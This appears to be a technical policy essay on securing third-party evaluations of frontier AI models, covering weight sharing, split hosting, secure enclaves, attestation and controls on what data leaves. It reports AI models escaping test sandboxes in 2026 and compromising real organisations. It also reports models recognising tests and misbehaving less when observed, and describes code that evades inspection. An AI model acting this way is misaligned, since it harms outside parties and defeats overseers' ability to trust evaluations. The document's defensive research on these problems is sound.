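| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
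| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |

An evaluator with a full copy of the model can read and change its internals, so the last two columns both apply. The risk of theft and accidental exposure is greater than with an evaluator that only sends queries. The files also reveal the model's architecture, which could help a competitor even if the competitor never ran the model.

These ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. They depend on what an evaluator can see or do, not on where the model is stored. An evaluator reading weights on the provider's server therefore gets the same rating as one with the files on its own disk, although the provider can cut off access only in the first case. The matrix probably understates the risk of theft when an evaluator holds a full copy. It may overstate the risk of manipulation, because altering that copy doesn't change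 the model that customers use.

Handing over the weights also increases the number of insiders who could steal them. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers. A provider can vet and monitor its own staff, but it has less control over the evaluator's employees and contractors.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also worried about insiders and attacks by states. They preferred that evaluators work on site but thought this was not yet feasible. A year later, METR was working inside Anthropic. Now that embedded evaluation exists, a provider has less reason to release its weights for tests that only require access to the model's internals. An evaluator that wants to hide its questions from the provider still has a reason to ask for the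 weights.

### What the evaluator takes on

Few evaluators have the hardware to run the largest models. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to grow beyond trillions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200, one of the GPU types that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 15 of them. Servers commonly hold eight, so the evaluator would need two servers, which would leave about 250 gigabytes for the model's working memory. At two bytes per parameter, the evaluator would need four servers.

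Renting these machines is easier than buying them, but it makes the cloud company the host, which might let it copy the weights or read the test. If the model is open-weight, only the test needs protecting. The provider of a proprietary model would have to trust both the evaluator and a cloud company that it may not have chosen.

The evaluator would also have to protect the weights from the attackers their owner worries about, including states. Hurel and colleagues recommend strong authentication, personnel screening, logging and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access. They assign all the technical measures to the developer, which makes sense while the model is on the developer's servers. Once the weights are on the evaluator's machines, the evaluator has to do most of this work, and a small non-profit may not have a security team.

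The contract would also have to settle what happens if the weights leak. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses on intellectual property, destruction of data and prompt notice of a breach. Such clauses can't make a leaked model secret again, and few evaluators could pay damages close to the model's development cost. Nor can the provider easily check that the evaluator has deleted every copy, just as an evaluator using an API can't easily check that the provider honours "zero data retention". A shared, neutral facility could take on some of these burdens, but both sides would then have to trust its operator.

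### Why a copy of the model is not the deployed system

Even an evaluator that holds the weights can't tell from them what customers are using, because the weights give it the model but not the system. Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which combines it with an interface, data pipelines, safety filters and other parts.

The provider could also give the evaluator a different version of the model from the one it sells. The evaluator can compute a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if any part of them changes. Two evaluators could compare fingerprints to confirm that they tested the same model. They would need evidence from the provider's servers to confirm that it is also the deployed model.

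Whether a model was tested behind a company's filters affects how to read CAISI's safety results. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the agency used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic notes that results from locally run weights describe the base models. A company that offers DeepSeek's model behind its own filters might block more of these requests. If CAISI reached the closed American models through an API, the providers' filters may have contributed to the lower figure.

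An open-weight model, though, has no single deployed system. Anyone can download the weights and, as AISI warns, remove the safeguards. It is therefore reasonable to test the bare model if the evaluator wants to know what a malicious user could do with it.

Evaluators sometimes want the same information about a closed model. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the American ones with system-level safeguards disabled, to measure the most the models could do. A full copy of a closed model would also work for that purpose, but not for testing the safeguards themselves.

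### How split hosting works

Split hosting suits tests of agents, because an agent needs somewhere to act. The evaluator builds a closed set of computers, called a sandbox, and connects the model to it through the scaffold. The steps of a run repeat in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the task to the model on the provider's servers.
2. The model replies with a command, such as an instruction to open a file.
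3. The scaffold runs the command in the evaluator's sandbox.
4. The scaffold sends the output back to the model, which replies with its next command.

The provider receives everything the evaluator sends to the model, including the task and the output of each command. The evaluator can withhold the marking program, the reference solution and any part of the sandbox the model never reaches. The further the model gets, the more of the sandbox the provider sees. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers that a model has to attack in 32 steps. The model reached step 17 on average, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its provider had hosted it and kept the logs, that one run would have revealed the full path.

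The following table gives the smallest colluding set for each arrangement, assuming that the evaluator owns its machines:

| Property | Full copy, open-weight model | Full copy, proprietary model | Split hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | Does not apply, because the weights are public | Evaluator alone | None without the provider |
| Secrecy of the test | None without the evaluator | None without the evaluator | Provider alone, for everything the model receives; none without the evaluator for the rest |
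| Correct execution | Evaluator alone | Evaluator alone; also provider alone, by handing over a different version | Provider alone, or evaluator alone |
| Honest reporting | Evaluator alone | Evaluator alone; also provider alone if it can block or edit the report | Evaluator alone; also provider alone if it can block or edit the report |

If the evaluator rents its machines, the cloud company could also interfere with the run.

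The four properties protect the provider, the evaluator and readers of the result. They don't protect people outside the test, whom a model could harm if it escapes the sandbox. RUSI's framework also largely omits this risk. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model as a separate class of risk, but concentrate on what people might do to the model, deliberately or by mistake. They published the framework in May 2026, two months before AI companies began to disclose such cases.

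### The containment failures of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the models had to find a secret string on another computer in a fictional network. The sandbox was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and all three treated the real systems as part of the simulation.

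Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the models reached the internet "from within or while interacting with" the environment of Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm. Anthropic also said that the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That description fits split hosting, with Irregular supplying the practice network and Anthropic keeping control of the weights.

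Irregular might have stopped Anthropic's models by closing their route to the internet. Anthropic might have stopped them by watching their commands as they produced them, but it ran the tests without the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Filters might have blocked the tests themselves, but monitoring doesn't have to block anything, so a provider could leave it on and alert the evaluator when a command goes outside the agreed network.

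The earliest incident dated to April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity themselves, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A no-logging agreement could have made this review much harder.

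Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The AI companies blamed a "misconfiguration" involving the firm. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning that the models had not broken through a working barrier. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, but that does not show that a Google model was involved.

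ITPro attributed all the incidents known at the time to Irregular's environment. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* links the firm to three incidents but not to two others. One of those two, the Hugging Face break-in, began in OpenAI's own ExploitGym environment. The other occurred while a different firm, Frontier Security, was testing a Kimi model with benchmark software from AISI. ComplexDiscovery's account is more convincing because it identifies who ran each environment. It also shows that running a test in the provider's own environment doesn't guarantee containment.

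Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also temporarily halted training, tightened its security procedures and made organisational changes. By 7 August, Irregular said it had no "current open issues".

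## How can a secure enclave keep both sides' secrets?

A secure enclave can hide the test from the provider and the weights from the evaluator at the same time.

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but a model needs readable weights and a readable question to compute an answer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that methods of computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. A machine therefore has to hold both the weights and the test questions in readable form while the test runs. An enclave hides them from the machine's operator and gives each side evidence of this before that side sends anything.

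### How the hardware hides data from the host

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read every program's memory, so the people who administer the server can too. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used enclave technologies, block this access to the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others.

The processor protects both sides' secrets by encrypting the virtual machine's memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. An administrator who copied the memory would get unreadable bytes. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip makes a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes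 to disk. The hardware also turns off debugging features that would let an administrator watch or alter a running program.

### How each side learns what the enclave is running

Memory encryption would be useless if the enclave ran a program that sent the questions to the provider. Each side therefore needs to know which software is inside before it sends a secret. The enclave proves this by attestation, which works in seven steps:

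1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. To measure a layer is to compute its fingerprint, also called a hash.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
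4. The person checking the enclave sends it a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the enclave's new public key and the nonce.
6. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
7. If everything matches, the checker encrypts its secret with the enclave's public key and sends it.

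The measurements form a chain. In a common scheme, the hardware keeps a running value R, and loading a new layer changes it to

R_new = H(R_old, H(layer)),

where H is the hash function. Software can extend R in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. A malicious layer therefore can't erase its own fingerprint, because the layer before it recorded that fingerprint before the malicious code ever ran.

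The nonce prevents a replay. Without it, a dishonest host could save a genuine report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and show the evaluator Monday's report. The public key in the report protects against a host that forwards a real enclave's report but directs the evaluator's questions to another machine. Only the enclave that produced the report holds the private key needed to decrypt those questions. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) uses the same techniques to protect private conversations with a language model, and also adds nonces to individual messages.

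A model's weights are too large to send by hand after each check, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design has the provider keep the encrypted weights in ordinary storage. The decryption key is kept in a key management system, a service that releases keys under fixed rules. The enclave sends this service its signed report. If the measurements in the report are on the approved list, the service encrypts the key so that only that enclave can read it, and sends it back.

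This makes the key service a target. If the provider keeps the service in its own cloud account, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can edit the rules and obtain the key without attacking the chip. The provider could run the service on its own machine, but would then have to build and secure the service itself, including the code that checks the reports. Putting the key service inside the enclave avoids sending the key over an outside network, but is harder to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

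### How a fingerprint becomes readable code

A measurement identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. The evaluator can read the source code of the enclave's software, but the computer runs a compiled version, and whoever compiled it could have added something. If the provider builds the software, the evaluator can't rule out a hidden function that copies its questions, and if the evaluator builds it, the provider can't rule out one that copies its weights.

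A reproducible build solves this, because the same source code always produces a file that is identical to the last bit. One party builds the software and publishes its measurement, and anyone else can rebuild it and compare. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution. The evaluator can rebuild the software itself or leave that to an auditor it trusts.

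Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, packing it with the libraries it needs and turning the package into an enclave image. When this isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled file with its source, or using a ready-made version that an outside group has checked. Both options are weaker, because the evaluator has to trust that the tools check enough of the file or that the outside group was careful.

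The Gemini trial described by Trask and colleagues was not fully reproducible. Google publishes the expected measurements and source code for the operating system inside its enclaves, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But only Google can rebuild an individual version exactly, because the build uses its private signing keys. The firmware below the operating system is closed source, so both sides have to trust the chip maker for it.

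An approved list can cover more than the program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. In an evaluation, such a policy would let the evaluator confirm that the model runs with the agreed instructions.

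### How the processor and the GPU work together

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. The weights and questions have to travel between the two over a connection inside the host's machine, and someone who tapped that connection could read them if they were unencrypted.

Nvidia's H100 and some other recent GPUs have an enclave mode of their own. The usual design links it to the processor's enclave:

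1. The enclave on the processor asks the GPU for a signed report, which shows that it is a genuine chip with its enclave mode switched on.
2. The two chips set up an encrypted channel.
3. The processor's enclave decrypts the weights and questions, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them over the channel.
4. The GPU decrypts them in its own private memory, runs the model and sends back encrypted results.

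The evaluator has to check both the processor and the GPU, because a sound report from the processor gives little assurance if the GPU is in ordinary mode.

In a variant described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, only the GPU gets the decryption key. The processor passes along data that it can't read, so it doesn't need an enclave. Another option is to attach a GPU that has no enclave mode to the processor's enclave and block other programs from using the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

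Encryption slows the link between the two chips but not the GPU's own computation, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the chips communicate. A model too large for one GPU also needs protected links between GPUs, and perhaps between servers.

### Why hiding data from the host isn't enough

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to protect customers' data from the company that runs the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share one enclave, so it must also protect each customer's data from the other.

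Suppose the provider's inference code and the evaluator's 1,000 biology questions are in the same enclave. The inference code has to read the questions to answer them. If it also had a network connection, it could send them to the provider. The chip would still sign an accurate report, because the enclave would be running the software that the report identifies. The evaluator's code could likewise read the weights and hide them in its results file.

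Trask and colleagues explain the simplest remedy with the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can load an enclave with a short program that takes both balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program, checks that the enclave is running it and then enters a balance, which neither the host nor the other millionaire can see.

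This works because both sides can read all the code. But a provider may not want to show its inference code, because that would reveal the model's architecture, and an evaluator may want to hide the code that runs and marks its test. Each would then have to approve a program that it can't fully read.

The proposed solution is to check each operation in the hidden code. A model's design may be secret, but it is built from ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, which open-source libraries like PyTorch provide. None of these operations sends data over a network or writes it where it could leave the enclave. The two sides agree on a list of them, and the provider can then black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on the list. If no listed operation can move data out of the enclave, no combination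 of them can either.

But this argument covers only where data can go directly. Hidden code could use only approved arithmetic and still detect a dangerous question and give it a safer answer, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. It could also hide fragments of the questions in a result that the provider later receives. Trask and colleagues say their method gives both sides confidence in privacy and correct execution, but the list supports the claim about privacy much better than the claim about correct execution.

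### The double-blind protocol

The full procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. For the 1,000 biology questions, it would go like this:

1. The provider and the evaluator agree to run the test, and one of them rents an enclave and starts it. Trask and colleagues say that this party's only special power is to switch the enclave off.
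2. Each side asks for a signed report and checks the measurements for itself.
3. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its asset. The evaluator downloads a fake model that accepts the same commands as the real one, and uses it to find errors in its test code. With a standard interface, the provider only has to name the interface.
4. Each side encrypts its real asset and its code, blacks out the parts it wants to hide, and uploads everything to the enclave.
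5. Each side reviews the other's code, along with the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides chose beforehand, which can be one of them or both.
7. The party that started the enclave shuts it down, and the memory keys disappear.

The mock version lets the evaluator debug its code without using the real model. Otherwise, every error message could reveal something about the real model, and the provider would have to approve each corrected version of the code.

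Google didn't complete the step with the approved list in the 2026 trial because Gemini's inference code uses some of Google's own operations as well as open-source ones, and rewriting them was too much work for the project. The evaluator, a non-profit named the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the result as a cryptographic "box" from which test questions can't reach later models. This fits the design, but in the trial AVERI still had to trust Google about part of the code.

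If the hardware is sound and both sides have approved safe software, the smallest colluding sets are:

| Property | Smallest colluding set |
|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | Host and hardware vendor together; evaluator alone if the approved code lets it take out enough internal data |
| Secrecy of the test | Host and hardware vendor together; provider alone if its hidden code can leak the questions |
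| Correct execution | Provider alone, by uploading a different model or hiding a substitution in its code; evaluator alone, if it marks the answers outside the enclave |
| Honest reporting | Evaluator alone, unless the enclave signs the score and someone else receives a copy; also provider alone if it can block or edit the report |

The enclave mainly improves secrecy. No other arrangement so far has protected both a closed model from the evaluator and an entire secret test from the developer. The enclave does less to ensure correct execution, because a fingerprint of the weights still doesn't show that customers get the same model.

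### Why evaluators want to see inside the model

The evaluator in this example needs only the model's answers. Some evaluators think answers are becoming less informative, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research and AVERI's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this recognition "evaluation awareness" and argues that it could make a deceptive model look safe.

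Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. To find out whether such remarks affect behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed the remarks, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted them. This is fairly direct evidence that o3 behaved better when it thought it was in a test. The experiment required more access to the model's written reasoning than an ordinary API gives, but no access to its internal computations.

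One reason to look further inside a model is that it may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, partly with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a particular property from a model's activations. It found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for written awareness. In another analysis, a tool that turns activations into text found such signs 16 per cent of the time when the model had written nothing about a test.

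The gap between 6.5 and 16 per cent shows how much the answer can depend on the tool. A probe might also respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as an artificial style of writing. Anthropic did this work on its own models, with full access and detailed knowledge, so outsiders might learn less from the same signals. Apollo also has an interest here, because evaluating models is its business. But Apollo is right that an evaluator that sees only text can't find what a model doesn't write down.

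At a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to see the model's raw reasoning, fine-tune the model, and get versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants them to have access to activations and to "steerable" models, in which they can suppress the internal signals associated with being tested. When Anthropic suppressed those signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased. As a general rule, Apollo says outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

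Apollo expects that such tests could take place in isolated environments, but leaves the design to others. An enclave is an obvious candidate. However, the protocol above assumes that little besides answers and scores leaves the enclave, and activations can reveal much more about a model than its answers do.

### An instrument panel for the model

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining a hardware enclave, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", and a controlled exit for the results. The interface would be a standard set of commands for examining a model's internals, and would give the evaluator signals to analyse but not the raw parameters. The paper also proposes three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently, so that providers can choose one they find acceptable.

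McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a similar architecture from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. They work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. Pour Demain's evaluation software allows four kinds of examination:

- **Activation capture** records the intermediate values that the model computes for a prompt.
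- **Representation steering** changes those values during a run, for example to weaken a signal that the model associates with tests.
- **Expert-routing analysis** shows which parts of the network handled each piece of text, in models that use only some of their parts at a time.
- **Input gradients** show how strongly each part of a prompt influenced the answer.

Steering would give Apollo something close to the steerable models it wants. But the four functions do not include fine-tuning (changing the model's weights), which Apollo considers part of the minimum.

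Pour Demain built its prototype with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. The tool attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, to a model's layers. As each layer finishes its computation, a hook copies the activations. The hooks run inside the enclave, so the evaluator can analyse the activations there without taking them out.

The ICML proposal describes the enclave hardware as ready for production, but says the interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain's prototype suggests that existing tools can do much of what such an interface needs, but it does not show that a provider could safely offer these functions to an evaluator trying to steal its model.

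The proposal's claim that providers will refuse this kind of access to protect their trade secrets is too sweeping, since OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internals. But an evaluator that wants to keep its method from the provider still needs something like an enclave.

### Controlling what leaves

Egress control is the set of rules on what data may leave the enclave, in what form and how much of it. OpenMined says the aim is to let out only "bounded, signed results". An illustrative calculation shows how much the choice of rules can matter.

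Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each through a model with 80 layers. For every token, each layer produces 8,192 activations of two bytes each. The evaluator could ask for all the activations, or run a probe inside the enclave and take out only one four-byte score for each prompt and layer.

| | Raw activations | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1,000 × 500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 1,000 × 80 × 4 bytes |
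| Size | About 655 GB | 320 KB |

The raw activations are about two million times larger. They are also larger than the model. A language model of this shape would typically have around 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each.

The activations would immediately reveal the number of layers and their width. They would also contain the input and output of every layer for 500,000 tokens. A competitor could use these pairs to train an imitation of each layer separately, which is much easier than imitating a whole model from its answers.

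The probe scores would reveal far less. They would show how strongly the model's activations point in one chosen direction at each layer, and that there are 80 layers, unless the enclave relabelled or combined them. Even if someone hid the weights in the scores, getting 130 GB of them out at 320 KB a time would take about 400,000 exports.

A limit on each export is not enough, though. A simple probe computes a score s from an activation h as

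s = w · h + b,

where w is a list of 8,192 numbers and b is one more. If the evaluator chooses w and b, each score gives it one equation about the 8,192 unknown values in h. With 8,192 suitably different probes, it could solve for all of them. The exports would add up to only 2.6 GB and would reveal the complete activations at one position in every prompt, for every layer. The enclave therefore has to count what an evaluator has taken out over the whole evaluation. It could also round the scores, which makes the equations less exact, or accept only probes that both sides approved beforehand.

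Two permitted outputs can also reveal a secret when combined. In most language models, the last step multiplies a token's final activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next word. An evaluator with both the final activations and the full scores for 8,192 suitably different tokens could solve for that matrix, which is part of the weights. The rules therefore have to cover combinations of outputs as well as individual outputs.

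McCann-Sayles and Verma note that providers can regard even the size of the weights, or of the code that serves them, as highly sensitive. An enclave hides the contents of its memory, but the host could still learn a file's size from the amount of encrypted data that arrives. The provider could hide the size by padding the file with meaningless data.

Size limits protect the evaluator much less than the provider. At about four characters per token, the evaluator's 1,000 prompts take up roughly 2 MB, a tiny fraction of the size of the weights. One export of 320 KB could hold about 160 of them, so a limit that makes stealing the weights hopeless would barely slow down a provider that wanted the prompts. The evaluator's protection depends more on who receives the export. If only the evaluator does, prompts hidden in it do no harm. A full transcript sent to the provider would give away the test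 even if nothing were hidden in it, because it contains the prompts.

But the provider has a good reason to inspect what the evaluator takes out, since it may include the provider's model. Bucknall and colleagues identified the same conflict in tests over an API, where a provider gets assurance by reading the prompts. The two sides could instead agree on a program that checks every export inside the enclave and blocks anything that breaks the rules. The provider would then know which rules applied without seeing the data. How well this works depends on how completely the rules cover what an evaluator might try, and nobody has yet publicly tested such rules against determined attackers.

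### What the enclave doesn't guarantee

An enclave can prove that a particular program ran, but not that the program is a good test. If the 1,000 biology questions are too easy, or the marking rubric contains errors, the score will be misleading even if the program runs correctly. An enclave also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

The outputs may also be harmful. An enclave that protects the evaluator's questions also hides the model's answers from the provider, even if they include a working recipe for a dangerous substance. As with a no-logging agreement, the provider has little chance of noticing misuse. It could put an automatic filter in the enclave, but the filter might block answers that the evaluator needs to see.

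The approved software may also have bugs. Trask and colleagues warn that a flaw in any layer, from the firmware to the test program, could undermine the enclave's protection. Attestation doesn't catch such flaws, because a faulty program still has a valid fingerprint. Enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine can run existing software with few changes, but they also include a complete operating system and many libraries that could contain flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

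Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its test software or its own weights, the measurements would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. But the process they describe measures each layer as it loads. A later change to a running program's memory would not alter that measurement, so the enclave would have to keep measuring its software throughout the test.

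## Who runs the enclave, and can that party be neutral?

An enclave runs on a computer that the provider, the evaluator or a third party owns, houses and can unplug. The abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* doesn't name its three deployment topologies, but the most basic difference between such arrangements is who physically controls the machine, because the host keeps some powers despite the encryption.

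### What the host can still do

Trask and colleagues claim that the party that launches an enclave can do nothing to it except switch it off. This is roughly right if that party is a customer renting a machine from a cloud company, because the customer never touches the hardware. The enclave's software must also give the customer no way to log in, since an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip had signed its report.

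The cloud company has more powers than its customer. A provider or evaluator that launches an enclave on its own server has all of them:

| Power | What the host could do with it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Stop a run that is going badly | A restarted enclave has new keys, so the evaluator must send its questions again and can count the attempts |
| Controlling the network | Delay or block messages | Encryption stops the host from reading them or changing them unnoticed |
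| Delaying updates | Leave known flaws in the firmware | The signed report covers the firmware's security version, so either side can refuse an old one |
| Observing timing and volume | Infer something about the prompts and answers | Padding, running many prompts at once, and releasing results only at the end |
| Holding the machine | Attach equipment to the chips | Inspection, seals and the choice of host |

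A host that can watch an enclave's activity and turn it off can bias the results. Suppose the provider hosts the test of 1,000 biology questions, and the model answers them one at a time at 50 tokens a second. A refusal takes 50 tokens, or 1 second, and a full answer takes 800 tokens, or 16 seconds. The provider can't read the text, but its power meters might show how long the GPU works on each question. It could then estimate how often the model refuses and, if the model is answering too many dangerous questions, cut the power and blame a fault. The evaluator would know that the run had failed but not why.

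Software attacks can reveal more than timing. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the program that manages a server's virtual machines was used to infer what a protected virtual machine was doing, or even to extract secrets from its memory.

Physical possession of the machine adds the most to a host's power over the enclave. Memory encryption protects against simple copying, but Intel and AMD do not claim that their enclaves protect against active tampering, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that cost less than $1,000, and note that recent physical attacks have extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. A host with such a key could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and both sides would send that machine their secrets.

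France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), concludes that enclaves make attacks harder but aren't secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. An evaluator faces this risk when a party with opposing interests owns the server.

### The provider, the evaluator or someone else

The next table gives the smallest colluding set for each secret, first if the chip withstands a physical attack by the host and then if it doesn't. It assumes that both sides have approved safe software with strict limits on exports.

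| Who hosts the enclave | Weights, chip holds | Test, chip holds | Weights, chip fails | Test, chip fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | None without the provider | Provider and hardware vendor | None without the provider | Provider alone |
| Evaluator | Evaluator and hardware vendor | None without the evaluator | Evaluator alone | None without the evaluator |
| Third party | Third party and hardware vendor | Third party and hardware vendor | Third party alone | Third party alone |

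An enclave at the provider is the easiest to arrange, because the weights stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this version, in which an inspector can be confident that the tests ran properly and the developer can't see them. The paper estimated that the method was one to four years away. It also said that it was unclear how well existing enclaves resist attackers, and that new chips might be necessary. With this placement, the evaluator faces the most capable potential attacker, because the provider has many hardware specialists and plenty of time with its own machines.

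An enclave at the evaluator puts the weights at risk instead. Model providers require cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract their models outside their own environments, according to NVIDIA, which sells the chips that are supposed to provide those guarantees. A failure would do more harm here than at the provider, because an evaluator can replace leaked questions but a provider can't recall leaked weights. Even if the evaluator is honest, a foreign intelligence service could break into its offices and attack the machine.

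A third party that hosts the enclave has no obvious use for the test questions or the model weights. But if the chip's protections fail, it can get both, whereas a provider hosting the enclave can gain only the questions because it already has the weights. Moving the machine to a third party therefore helps only if that party is less likely or less able to attack it than the host it replaces.

### A third party with and without an enclave

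If both sides trust a third party, they could also send it the model and the test and let it run the evaluation on an ordinary server. Rajore and colleagues built both versions into TRUCE, their open-source evaluation platform. If the third party's machine also marks the answers, and the enclave's chip withstands attack, the smallest colluding sets are:

| Property | Third party computes in the clear | Third party hosts an enclave |
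|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | Third party alone | Third party and hardware vendor |
| Secrecy of the test | Third party alone | Third party and hardware vendor |
| Correct execution | Third party alone; also provider alone, by supplying a different model | Third party and hardware vendor; also provider alone, by supplying a different model or hiding a substitution in its code |
| Honest reporting | Third party alone; also evaluator alone, if it publishes the score | Evaluator alone, unless the enclave signs the score and someone else receives a copy |

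In both cases, a provider with the right to block or edit the report can also prevent honest reporting on its own.

The enclave slows a small model only slightly. On an Nvidia H100, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.05298 seconds per question for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an unprotected machine, and 0.05354 seconds in an enclave. Over the whole test of 5,153 questions, the difference is about three seconds in four and a half minutes.

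A better reason to compute in the clear is that the third party can inspect what it runs. It can search the provider's inference code for a hidden substitution, check whether the questions make sense, and report it if the model writes a working recipe for a weapon. The host of an enclave can do none of this. Without an enclave, an honest and competent third party would therefore be better able to ensure correct execution, but less able to protect both secrets.

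Rajore and colleagues also tested a cryptographic method that needs no third party. The provider and the evaluator each use their own machine, and the two machines exchange encrypted data throughout the computation. Both sides have to know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both sides follow the protocol. At the measured speed, the same Llama 2 test would take about 17.6 hours and transfer about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 gigabytes per question, so for large models the parties still have to agree on a host.

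### Who could be a neutral host

Whether a host is neutral depends partly on who pays it and who could put pressure on it. The host of an enclave doesn't have to hold any decryption keys, because each side can keep its own. The four main candidates differ in other ways:

| Candidate | Who pays | Who holds the decryption keys | Whose law applies | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | The side that rents the machine | Each side, or the cloud's key service for convenience | That of the data centre's location and the company's home country | Its customers, who may include the provider |
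| Government laboratory | Taxpayers | Each side, unless the law demands access | That of its own country | Its government |
| Non-profit escrow body | Both sides through fees, or donors | Each side, or the escrow body | That of the country where it is based and where its machines stand | Its funders, and a cloud company if it rents machines |
| Jointly governed facility | Its members | Shared, so that no member can decrypt alone | That of the host country, limited by agreement | Its members and the host country |

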